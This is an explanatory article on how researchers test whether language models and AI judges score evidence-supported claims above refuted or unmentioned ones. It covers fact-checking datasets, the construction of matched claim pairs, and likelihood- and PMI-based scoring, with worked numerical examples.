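# Ranking supported against unsupported claims: testing whether language models prefer factually grounded statements

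## What does it mean to rank a supported claim above an unsupported one?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent text that sometimes gets the facts wrong. To study this problem without having a model write anything, a tester can pair a claim that a piece of evidence supports with one it doesn't support, and check which the model scores higher. Over many pairs, how often the model scores the supported claim higher measures how closely its scores follow the evidence. Researchers also run this test on the systems that developers use to grade and train language models.

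In an invented example, the evidence is a single sentence: "The bridge opened in 1932 and was widened in 1959." Three claims each relate to it differently.

| Claim | Relation to the evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was widened in 1959. | Supported | The evidence contains it almost word for word. |
| The bridge opened in 1959. | Refuted | The evidence gives 1932 as the opening year. |
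| The bridge was painted in 1959. | Not mentioned | Nothing in the evidence bears on paint. |

The evidence is the text, table or figure that the tester uses to judge both claims in a pair. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, and it counts as supported only if all of its content follows from the evidence. For example, if the evidence shows that a bridge was widened in 1959 but gives no cost, the claim "The bridge was widened in 1959 at great expense" is unsupported, even though most of it follows. Unsupported claims include both those that the evidence refutes and those that it does not mention. Each test pair contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim of either kind.

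A score is any number that a model attaches to a claim. Language models supply one without any special arrangement. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in "The bridge was widened in 1959" gives the model's probability for the claim as a whole. If that number is higher than the one for "The bridge opened in 1959", the model has ranked the pair correctly. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this happens. With $N$ pairs, evidence $E_i$, supported claim $c_i^+$, unsupported claim $c_i^-$ and score $s$,

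$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : s(c_i^+, E_i) > s(c_i^-, E_i)\,\}.$$

Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as an error. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) also counted equal scores as errors in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*.

Researchers often write that a model "prefers" the supported claim. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) uses the word to mean that the model assigns that claim a higher score. A preference in this sense is a pattern in the scores across many pairs of claims. It doesn't imply that the model wants anything or believes the claim.

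### Refuted and not mentioned

The three relations in the table match the labels in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia: Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Annotators decided whether the selected sentences, taken alone, gave them strong reason to believe a claim or stronger reason to reject it. Refuted claims were sometimes hard to tell apart from claims that were not mentioned. "Shakira is Canadian" looks refuted by a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the researchers told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo unless they found something more explicit. Similarly, "The bridge opened in 1959" counts as refuted only if we assume that a bridge opens once, since it can reopen after a widening. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was respectable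 but left real disagreement about the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Many tests merge the two kinds of unsupported claim. Falke and colleagues marked a summary sentence incorrect if it contradicted the article or added information the article lacked, which is reasonable because everything in a summary should come from its source. But merging the two kinds makes an accuracy figure harder to interpret. Every word of the refuted claim, "The bridge opened in 1959", occurs in the evidence, whereas the word "painted" in the other claim does not. A system that only checked for shared vocabulary would accept the refuted claim and reject the one about paint, so its overall accuracy would depend on how many claims of each kind the test included.

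Research on summarization uses a similar but not identical distinction. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call unsupported content a hallucination. It is intrinsic if the summary misuses material from the document, and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former London mayor. The article names Khan and discusses the mayoralty, but it does not confirm that he had held the office. So a claim made entirely from the document's material can still be one that the document neither confirms nor contradicts.

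### Supported and true

A claim is supported when a particular text backs it, whether or not the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) checks for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. "According to the evidence, the bridge was widened in 1959" passes. The check deliberately excludes the quality of the source, which is measured separately.

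If workers did paint the bridge in 1959, the claim about paint is true but still unsupported, because a reader could not learn it from the evidence. Tam and colleagues apply the same rule to a news story about a woman who fell from Peveril Point. A summary that replaces the name with "a cliff" fails, even though Peveril Point is a cliff, because the article does not contain that fact. If the evidence has a misprint and the widening actually took place in 1958, "The bridge was widened in 1959" is fully supported even though it is false.

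Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used a stricter definition of "supported" in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They told their human raters not to count an answer as supported if they knew it was false, whatever quotation came with it. Under that rule, a rater who knew the bridge's history would reject the misprinted date, but other raters would accept it. Even so, the researchers concluded from their tests that supported claims are not always true, because their system could select misleading quotations from authoritative sources.

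How often unsupported claims turn out to be true varies between studies. In the summarisation systems that Maynez and colleagues examined, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (details not found in the source document) were also factually wrong. But those systems date from 2020 or earlier, and the ones that started from a pretrained model already added true details more often than the others did. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, a 2026 study of models with access to tools, 11 of the 21 answers that lacked the evidence they needed were right by accident. That proportion should not be taken as a natural rate, because the experimenters completed each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one of which made the model's answer right and the other wrong. *EvidenceRL* (2026) calls a correct answer that the evidence contradicts a "lucky guess" and a wrong answer that the evidence supports a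 "grounded error".

Recalling facts and keeping to a supplied document also appear to be separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) graded the written answers of 15 models on two benchmarks, one for faithfulness to a supplied document and one for factual questions answered from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with the document and 30.7% from memory, but that gap alone shows little because the researchers had selected the memory questions to be hard. The results for two stronger models are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro on faithfulness, 74.2% to 69.0%, but lost to it on memory, 63.2% to 76.4%.

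### Why compare two claims

A tester could show the model one claim at a time and have it label each as supported or unsupported. If the model's output is a number, somebody has to choose a cut-off. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) tunes its cut-off on a few labelled examples. But a claim's probability depends on much besides its support. Suppose the evidence supports "The bridge was widened in 1959" but not "The bridge opened in 1959", and a model gives them log-probabilities of −14 and −17 (log-probabilities are negative, and values nearer zero mean more probable). Suppose a third claim, about the bridge's pneumatic caissons, is also supported but gets −30 because it is full of rare words. Any cut-off low enough to accept the caisson claim also accepts the wrong opening date. Comparing the two 1959 claims with each other avoids this problem.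 They concern the same bridge and year in nearly the same words, so topic and difficulty stay roughly fixed while the relation to the evidence changes.

How well a score ranks statements is separate from how usable it is as a probability. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured both for ten kinds of score on true and false statements. Their ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement outscores a randomly drawn false one, with 0.5 for guessing. Their calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a score implies and the actual frequency of true statements. On English statements, perplexity (how improbable a text is, adjusted for length) had an AUROC of 0.72 but a calibration error of 0.48, the worst of the ten. The score with the smallest calibration error, 0.12, ranked barely better than guessing, at 0.55. The researchers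 had to rescale perplexity to run from 0 to 1 before they could treat it as a confidence, which probably explains part of its poor calibration. Rescaling doesn't affect ranking as long as it preserves the order of the scores.

A model can pass this comparison while assigning a high probability to both claims about the bridge, as long as it ranks them correctly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would accept the wrong opening date on its own. To test this, a tester can keep the matched claims but go back to having the model label each one. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does this with true and false claims that differ only in one object, such as the language in "The official language of S is O", and the model must judge each claim separately as TRUE or FALSE.

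### With the evidence and without it

Two similar versions of the test measure different things. In one, the model receives the evidence followed by the claim, and a high ranking accuracy suggests that its scores respond to the evidence. Tam and colleagues use this version, with a news article as the evidence. In the other, the tester uses the evidence only to decide which claim is right, and the model has to rely on what it learnt in training. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. The models it tests see the text that precedes the claim in its original document, but that text need not contain the fact in question.

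Removing the evidence changes which pairs make sense. "The bridge" no longer identifies a particular bridge, so the claims have to name one that is real and well enough documented for a model to have learnt about it. The claim about paint also becomes unsuitable as the unsupported claim. It may well be true, and a model that scored it highly would then lose a point only because the tester's source left that fact out. The unsupported claim therefore has to be false, and the supported claim is now treated as true, which works only as far as the source is reliable.

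A model shown the evidence can still rely on memory. If the bridge is famous, the model could rank the claims correctly without using the supplied sentence. The clearest way to separate the two influences is to supply evidence that conflicts with common knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the document places the Games gives the real location but misreports the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes the same point with a false founding year for Google. In a ranking test, the claim about Mars should rank higher when the document is shown, and the claim about Paris should rank higher when it is not.

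### Which systems face the test

Four kinds of system score claims in this research. A language model supplies the probability of the claim's tokens, as above. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates the probability that the claim follows from the evidence. A reward model is trained on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, and it gives any new response a single number. Developers use that number to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. In the system of Menick and colleagues, for example, a reward model scored a batch of candidate answers and the user saw the top one. Here "preference" has a second meaning, since the reward model predicts what human raters would prefer. An AI judge is a language model prompted to choose which of two texts is better, or better supported. It may give no numbers, in which case the text it chooses counts as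 having the higher score. Judges can also assess claims one at a time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 1,500 questions, each with a correct and an invented answer, and has the judges assess each of the 3,000 answers separately against the supplied evidence.

The test in its present form dates from 2019, when Falke and colleagues checked whether entailment models ranked a correct summary sentence above an incorrect one with the same content. In 2021 Lee and colleagues used a language model's perplexity as the score instead, placing the evidence before the claim, and applied it to fact-checking. Two benchmarks based on likelihoods followed. In 2022 Tam and colleagues gave the model an article and compared its likelihoods for two summaries, and in 2023 Muhlgay and colleagues compared a true sentence with three false ones without showing the model the source of the answer. Researchers then began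 to test AI judges as well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists eight benchmarks for these judges, including RewardBench and JudgeBench, in which every item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It describes the chosen response as the one that humans or GPT-4 preferred, and they can prefer a response for its tone or completeness as well as for its support.

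## How are fair pairs of claims made?

In a fair pair, the two claims differ in whether the evidence supports them and in as little else as possible. This is hard because making a claim false means changing its words, which can itself change the score a language model gives it. In the table below, the evidence is "The bridge opened in 1932 and was widened in 1959" and the supported claim is "The bridge opened in 1932". Each row gives a second claim that breaks one requirement.

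| Requirement | Faulty second claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence for both claims | "The tunnel opened in 1959", which the tester judges against another text | The scores may differ because one text is harder to read. |
| Verified labels | "The bridge opened before 1950", which the tester wrongly marks as unsupported | A model that scores this claim higher loses a point, although the evidence supports both. |
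| Equal fluency | "The bridge opened in widened" | A model can rank the pair by grammar alone. |
| Similar length and wording | "The bridge opened to cyclists, pedestrians and motor traffic in 1959" | Every extra word lowers a claim's probability, so the longer claim tends to lose whatever the evidence is. |
| No self-contradiction | "The bridge opened in 1959 and was widened in 1940" | No evidence could support this claim, so a model can reject it without any. |

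Wrong labels lower the accuracy of a model that reads the evidence well, while the other faults mostly raise the accuracy of a model that ignores the evidence.

### Claims that people have already labelled

The easiest source of pairs is an existing fact-checking collection. FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Thorne and colleagues gave annotators random sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims that each stated a single fact. The annotators then paraphrased or negated the claims, replaced something in them with something similar or dissimilar, or made them more general or more specific. Annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled the results. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 marked NotEnoughInfo. The development and test sets each have 3,333 claims per label, and another set, reserved for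 a competition, has 6,666 per label.

FEVER's claims do not come in pairs. One supported claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA", which follows from two Wikipedia pages combined. A tester could look for a refuted partner among FEVER's other claims about the riots, but it would probably concern a different fact in different words. The tester could also write one, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Testers should avoid simply adding "not", because if the word appears mainly in false claims, a model can rank many pairs correctly just by giving sentences with that word lower scores. Most of FEVER's annotators had trouble negating a claim any other way, so the researchers changed the interface to highlight claims that contained "not".

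FEVER's labels are fairly reliable. The researchers checked 227 examples and found only four wrong labels, although the selected evidence was insufficient in other cases. Unchecked labels are riskier. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset, WikiFactCheck-English, that counts a Wikipedia sentence as supported if it has a citation. The paper's own study of 1,485 biographical articles found that about 30% of the claims in the body of an article were not supported by the sources it cited, and about 22% of the claims in the opening section were not supported by the body. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o-mini made the judgements, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators in a pilot. They are still high enough that a tester should check the supported claims as carefully as the false ones.

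### False claims made by rules and by models

A tester can make a closely matched pair by taking a supported sentence and changing it according to a rule. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, did this to train a classifier called FactCC. Their program takes a sentence from a news article, so the article supports it, and then swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes a negation. In one example, a sentence about snow in Atlanta changes from "was predicted" to "wasn't predicted", and in another, a $12.6 million lien becomes one of $3.45 million. The program can produce many such sentences with almost no effort, and each differs from the original by a word or two.

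The altered sentences are not always fluent. The program picks replacement names at random from the article and treats people, places and institutions as one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A language model would probably rate that phrase as unlikely with or without the article. Later programs swap names only for others of the same type. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) alters summaries this way for a ranking test, on the principle that a better summarisation model should be more likely to generate the correct summary than the altered one. *GO FIGURE* (2020) also matches names by type but leaves control over length to future work.

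A swap can also leave the claim true. *CLIFF* (2021) starts from a sentence about an owl found emaciated in Flintshire and replaces the county with Bettisfield, a place name from the same article. But Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire, so the new sentence may still be true. Checking this requires reading the article, which a program that labels every swap as false does not do.

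A language model can supply the false wording instead. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) describe one such method, MFMA, in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*. They hide some of the names and noun phrases in an article and its summary, and train BART, a model that restores damaged text, to reconstruct the summary. Because part of the article is missing, BART often fills the gaps with something plausible but wrong. In one correct summary, the football manager Guus Hiddink was coaching Russia and in charge of Chelsea until the end of the season. In BART's version, he was in charge of "the country". When BART was given none of the article, its version made him President of Russia.

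The result depends on how much of the article is hidden. For a report on Tropical Storm Andrea, hiding 40% of the names and noun phrases reproduced the original summary with little change except a misspelt name, so the summary that was meant to be false was still supported. Hiding 80% produced a storm "moving north at 12 mph (6 mph)", which contradicts itself. The researchers wanted training data for a classifier, where some bad examples do limited harm. In a test, a mislabelled pair causes a right answer to be marked wrong, and a model can spot a self-contradictory claim without using the evidence, so someone has to check each pair.

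The remaining source is errors that models make unprompted. Kryściński and colleagues quote a summary in which a quadriplegic man called Nyia Parler, left in the woods for days, cannot be extradited. In the article, Parler is the man's mother, and she is the one who cannot be extradited. The summary reads naturally enough, and its details come from the article. A tester can make a pair by correcting the sentence with as few changes as possible or by finding a correct summary of the same article. The second option is easier but gives up control over length and wording.

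These errors are expensive to collect because people have to find them. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing, found that annotators agreed too little, and labelled their 1,434 development and test sentences themselves. They also note that Falke and colleagues needed 12 annotations per example to reach an agreement of 0.75. Tam and colleagues also relied on human-annotated summaries.

### Why artificial errors are a poor substitute

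Rule-made errors differ from the errors that models make, which weakens the case for using them in pairs. Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared the two in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They sorted errors by what they concerned (a name or number, an event, or some other noun phrase) and by whether the wrong material came from the article or from outside it. When BART summarised BBC articles, 60% of its errors brought in outside material. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had few errors, and most of those garbled an event while shortening or joining sentences. One summary placed two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital elsewhere after a trip there. FactCC's rules hardly ever produce an error like this. When they did misstate an event using the article's own material, they had almost always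 swapped a pronoun.

Goyal and Durrett then trained error detectors on artificial errors. The detectors scored over 90% on artificial errors held back from training. The best detector reached 76.7% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On real summaries of BBC articles, the detectors scored between 50.9% and 54.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores were still lower on real summaries than on artificial errors when the training errors came from a paraphrasing model's lower-ranked outputs instead of from rules.

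These detectors are weak by current standards, and a stronger model might do much better on the real errors. But its accuracy on swapped names would still mainly show how well it notices swapped names. Training on natural errors from one source doesn't ensure that a detector works on another source either. A detector trained on 2,000 human-annotated BBC summaries reached 78.7% on other BBC summaries, but no detector trained on them exceeded 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Errors from the summarisation systems of 2021 may be just as unrepresentative of the errors models make today.

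### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

Every method so far edits or writes a false claim, and the false claim can carry traces of how it was made. A tester can avoid this by keeping the claim fixed and changing the evidence, so that the same sentence is supported in one case and unsupported in the other.

Wikipedia's edit history contains many suitable changes. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) describes VitaminC, a dataset built partly from them. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 changed a fact. For each of these, other annotators wrote two claims where they could, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one with the opposite pattern. When editors raised the sales figure for the Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, one claim put sales at less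 than 5 million and the other at more than 5 million. The two claims have nearly the same words, and neither repeats a sales figure from the evidence. The researchers had asked for this because supported claims would otherwise share more words with the evidence than refuted ones. Including invented revisions to FEVER's evidence, VitaminC has 488,904 combinations of a claim and a piece of evidence.

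A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of the cases where the evidence had changed. When Schuster and colleagues added VitaminC to the training data, the figure rose to 86%.

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to scientific claims, using sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Annotators first confirmed that a table or figure supported the sentence. They then altered the table or figure so that it no longer supported the sentence, for instance by changing a cell, swapping two row names, flipping a graph or exchanging the labels in a legend. The first release had 352 such pairs in its development set. Both members of a pair contain the same claim, so a model cannot use the claim's wording to tell which member is supported.

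Altered evidence needs checking too. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition based on this dataset and audits the pairs the system got wrong. In one pair, the only edit made a p-value more significant and left the direction of the effect unchanged, so the claim still held. The organisers confirmed the three clearest cases of this kind. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised release with 338 refuted development samples, down from 352. The original development file also listed the supported version of each pair first, so a program that broke ties by picking the first version would have chosen correctly without reading either.

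Bao and colleagues attribute most of their system's errors to swapped legends and category labels, which they regard as undetectable because the altered chart is internally consistent. That would matter if the task were to detect tampering, but the task is to compare the chart with the claim, so reading the legend should be enough if the new legend really refutes the claim. Their system ranked 88.9% of the legend swaps correctly, against 96.7% of the table-cell edits, so legend swaps look harder but mostly not impossible.

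The competition also showed how much easier it is to compare two versions than to judge one. The six top-ranked systems used the pairing, typically by comparing both versions of the evidence and giving them opposite labels. The best of them labelled both versions correctly for 98.1% of claims, while the best system that judged each version separately managed 73.8%. The same gap appears within a single model. In tests by Bao and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 chose the supporting version 97.7% of the time when it was given both, but labelled both correctly only 74.4% of the time when it was given one at a time. (Guessing would give 50% and 25%.)

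### Crossing two claims with two pieces of evidence

Suppose claim A is "The bridge opened in 1932", claim B is "The bridge opened in 1959", and evidence $E_1$ supports A. A model that scores A higher given $E_1$ may favour 1932 whatever the evidence is. To check, the tester scores both claims again given evidence $E_2$, which supports B. VitaminC's paired claims allow this comparison.

The four scores can be broken down into three parts:

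$$s(c \mid E) = a(c) + b(E) + m(c, E).$$

Here $a(c)$ is the model's fixed liking for a claim, meaning the part of the score that stays the same whatever the evidence is. The term $b(E)$ is the effect that a piece of evidence has on every claim alike, and $m(c,E)$ is whatever depends on the combination of the two, including support. Under $E_1$, A's lead over B is

$$s(A \mid E_1) - s(B \mid E_1) = [a(A) - a(B)] + [m(A,E_1) - m(B,E_1)].$$

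The general effect of the evidence, $b(E_1)$, has dropped out, but the liking for one claim over the other is still there. Under $E_2$, A's lead is

$$s(A \mid E_2) - s(B \mid E_2) = [a(A) - a(B)] + [m(A,E_2) - m(B,E_2)].$$

Both leads contain the same term $a(A) - a(B)$, so subtracting the second from the first removes it:

$$[s(A \mid E_1) - s(B \mid E_1)] - [s(A \mid E_2) - s(B \mid E_2)]$$
$$= [m(A,E_1) - m(B,E_1)] - [m(A,E_2) - m(B,E_2)].$$

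The result, which we can call the contrast, measures how far a change of evidence moves the scores towards the claim that the new evidence supports. Here are invented log-probabilities for three models:

| Effect of the evidence | A under E1 | B under E1 | A under E2 | B under E2 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −13 | −10 | −13 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Weak | −10 | −13 | −11 | −12 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
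| Strong | −10 | −13 | −13 | −10 | 3 − (−3) = 6 |

The model in the first row always picks 1932, which is right under $E_1$ and wrong under $E_2$, so it gets half the comparisons right and never both. The evidence shifts the second model's scores, but too little to overcome its bias toward 1932, so it gets the same results. Only the contrast distinguishes these two models. The model in the third row gets both comparisons right.

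Simpler designs cancel only one of the unwanted terms. Comparing two claims against the same evidence removes $b(E)$ but keeps the model's preference for a claim regardless of the evidence. SciClaimEval compares one claim against two versions of the evidence, which removes that preference but keeps $b(E)$. If altering a figure left visible marks that lowered the score of any claim shown with it, the claim would score higher with the original figure because of those marks.

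The cancellation also assumes that the liking adds the same amount to a score every time, which can fail on a scale with a maximum. Suppose a judge rates claims out of 10 and, with no liking for either claim, gives the supported one 9 and the other 5. A's lead is then 4 under $E_1$ and −4 under $E_2$, so the contrast is 4 − (−4) = 8. Now add a liking of 3 points for A. Under $E_1$, A's score would rise to 12 but is capped at 10, so its lead is 5. Under $E_2$, A gets 8 and B gets 9, a lead of −1. The contrast falls to 6, although the judge is just as sensitive to the evidence as before.

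Nor does crossing rule out copying. If $E_1$ mentions only 1932 and $E_2$ only 1959, a model that raises the score of any claim containing a word from the evidence will get both comparisons right. The tester can prevent this by putting both years in both texts:

- $E_1$: "The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1959."
- $E_2$: "The bridge opened in 1959 and the tunnel in 1932."

The two texts now contain the same words, and a model has to connect each year with the right structure.

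### Refuted or not mentioned?

In the crossed example, the evidence refutes the unsupported claim. Such a claim can reuse the evidence's words, so it tests whether the scores depend on how the evidence connects those words. An unsupported claim can instead add a plausible detail that the evidence does not mention, which tests whether such details lower the scores. This second test matters for summaries and cited answers, where an invented detail may not contradict anything in the source.

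The source of the false material does not determine whether the evidence refutes a claim or just doesn't mention it. *GO FIGURE* takes its replacement names either from the same document or from other documents, but claims made with names from other documents are not necessarily "not mentioned". For example, when *CLIFF* has a model refill the sentence about the owl, the new sentence puts the bird in "a field in South Yorkshire". The evidence puts it in Flintshire, which refutes the claim, assuming that the owl was found only once.

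Claims that are not mentioned also need to be paired with a text on the same subject that neither supports nor refutes them. FEVER records no evidence for its NotEnoughInfo claims, so Thorne and colleagues trained their classifiers by pairing these claims with a sentence from the most similar Wikipedia page or a random sentence from Wikipedia. A random sentence is usually about another subject, so a model can tell from the topic alone that it is irrelevant. In VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues match the evidence more closely by using Wikipedia revisions. When a revision only adds a fact, the new sentence supports a claim about that fact and the old one does not mention it, while the rest of the text stays much the same. About 69,000 of VitaminC's claim-evidence pairs have evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim.

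A tester can cross these claims too. One text might report that workers painted the bridge in 1959 and the other that they widened it, with one claim for each event. Each claim is then supported by one text and not mentioned in the other. But the supporting text will usually share a key word with its claim, so a model could simply match "painted" with "painted". A harder version uses a text that mentions painting but leaves open whether it happened, such as "In 1959 engineers proposed painting the bridge."

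## How is a preference read from a model's scores?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a tester can combine these probabilities into a score for a claim in several ways. Different methods can rank the same two claims in opposite orders, even for the same model.

Suppose the evidence is again "The bridge opened in 1932 and was widened in 1959." The supported claim is "The bridge was widened in 1959." and the refuted claim is "The bridge opened in 1959." A hypothetical model divides the supported claim into 8 tokens, counting two for "widened" and one for the full stop, and the refuted claim into 6.

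| | Supported claim | Refuted claim | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood with the evidence | −12.0 | −10.5 | Refuted |
| Log-likelihood without the evidence | −24.0 | −21.6 | Refuted |
| Length-normalised log-likelihood, with the evidence | −12.0 / 8 = −1.50 | −10.5 / 6 = −1.75 | Supported |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | −12.0 + 24.0 = 12.0 | −10.5 + 21.6 = 11.1 | Supported |
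| Length-normalised PMI | 12.0 / 8 = 1.50 | 11.1 / 6 = 1.85 | Refuted |

### Log-likelihood, with and without a correction for length

The log-likelihood of a claim $c$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, given evidence $E$, is

$$\log P(c \mid E) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(c_t \mid E, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so log-likelihood favours short claims. It also favours common words, and "opened" is more common than "widened". Both biases favour the refuted claim here.

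Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity}(c \mid E) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(c \mid E)\right).$$

The supported claim has a perplexity of about 4.5 and the refuted claim about 5.8. Lower perplexity means a higher average log-probability, so perplexity and average log-probability always rank a pair the same way.

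Dividing by length introduces a different bias, because an easily predicted token lowers the total only slightly but raises the average. The second piece of "widened" is nearly certain once the first has appeared, as are the later pieces of a long name copied from the evidence. The score also depends on how the model splits words. If this model kept "widened" whole and the total stayed at −12.0, the average would fall from −1.50 to −1.71, just above the refuted claim's −1.75.

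### Subtracting the claim's own familiarity

PMI measures how much the evidence raises a claim's log-likelihood:

$$\text{PMI}(c, E) = \log P(c \mid E) - \log P(c).$$

The second term estimates the model's baseline preference for the claim, regardless of the evidence. The crossed design in the previous section needed a second piece of evidence to cancel this preference, but PMI needs only one.

By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals $\log P(E \mid c) - \log P(E)$. The evidence is the same for both claims, so in theory PMI is higher for the claim that would make the evidence more probable. This is close to support but not identical, because a claim that repeats the evidence's rarer words makes the evidence easier to predict, whether or not it connects those words correctly. In the example, the refuted claim gains 11.1 from evidence that contradicts it, nearly as much as the supported claim's 12.0.

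Length-normalised PMI divides the gain by the number of tokens, so it equals the average log-probability with the evidence minus the average without it. The supported claim led by 0.60 per token without the evidence (−3.00 against −3.60) but by only 0.25 with it. This is a problem for the normalised log-likelihood in the table, which picked the right claim even though the evidence had moved the per-token scores towards the wrong one.

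Plain PMI adds up the gains in log-probability that the evidence gives to a claim's tokens, so it can favour longer claims, which have more tokens that can gain. Normalised PMI averages the gains instead. It favours short claims made mostly of words from the evidence, because a word like "was" gains little and lowers the average.

The term $\log P(c)$ is also hard to estimate. Holtzman, West and colleagues found in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic probabilities to sentences with nothing before them, so they kept a short generic lead-in. To score reasons why a bar closed, they compared each reason's probability after "The bar closed because" with its probability after "because" alone. They call this domain conditional PMI. A tester could similarly put "Claim:" before each claim, both with and without the evidence.

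### How much the choice of score changes the results

Holtzman and colleagues compared these scores on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three of them, where guessing gives about 25%. OpenBookQA and ARC Easy contain science questions, and HellaSwag tests choosing the right continuation of a passage. The first column of figures shows accuracy when the prompt was only the generic lead-in.

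| Questions | No question shown | Log-likelihood | Length-normalised | Domain PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

A different score performs best on each set, and the first column helps explain why. On OpenBookQA, the right answers were less probable on their own than the wrong ones, so subtracting that probability helped. On the other two sets, the right answers were more probable on their own, so PMI removed useful information. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many wrong endings in HellaSwag, which GPT-2 had written, were strange sentences even without the context, and that many right answers in ARC Easy were stock phrases.

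In a test of support, the tester wants to discard how strange a claim sounds, because a model that rejects a claim for sounding strange hasn't used the evidence. The score with the highest accuracy may therefore be the worst measure of sensitivity to evidence. A tester who tries four scores and reports only the best will also overstate the result.

It is safer to choose the main score before seeing the results and report the others beside it. Reporting all four scores takes little extra computation, since each claim only has to be scored once with the evidence and once without. The results should include the accuracy without the evidence and the share of pairs on which the scores disagree. Tam and colleagues also compared four scoring functions in their test on news summaries.

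### Competing wordings

A model assigns probability to a sentence's exact wording, not to its meaning. Different wordings of the same idea therefore compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

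Another test reversed the direction of prediction. When the model predicted the reason for the bar's closing, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and a slightly different late hour about −20. When the reason came first and the model predicted that the bar closed, the log-probability was about −12 for both. The model was scoring the same words each time, so probability was no longer divided among alternative reasons.

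Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could change a ranking. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other answers share the remaining 0.10. Even if all those other answers meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, and it would still rank second. Competition can change the ranking only if the remaining probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. When the researchers showed instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers on any of their three datasets.

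That reassurance doesn't apply to whole sentences. In the bridge example, the two claims have probabilities of about 0.000006 and 0.00003, so nearly all the probability belongs to other sentences. Some of those are paraphrases, such as "Workers widened the bridge in 1959". A claim with many natural paraphrases can therefore get a low log-likelihood even when the total probability of its meaning, summed over all its wordings, is high. Matched wording reduces the problem, because both claims can usually be paraphrased in similar ways.

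PMI is less clearly helpful for newer models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it raised accuracy when the model didn't see the options but generally lowered accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing them. They also point out that PMI introduces its own form of competition, because an option that would answer many different questions gets a lower PMI on each of them.

### What else a probability contains

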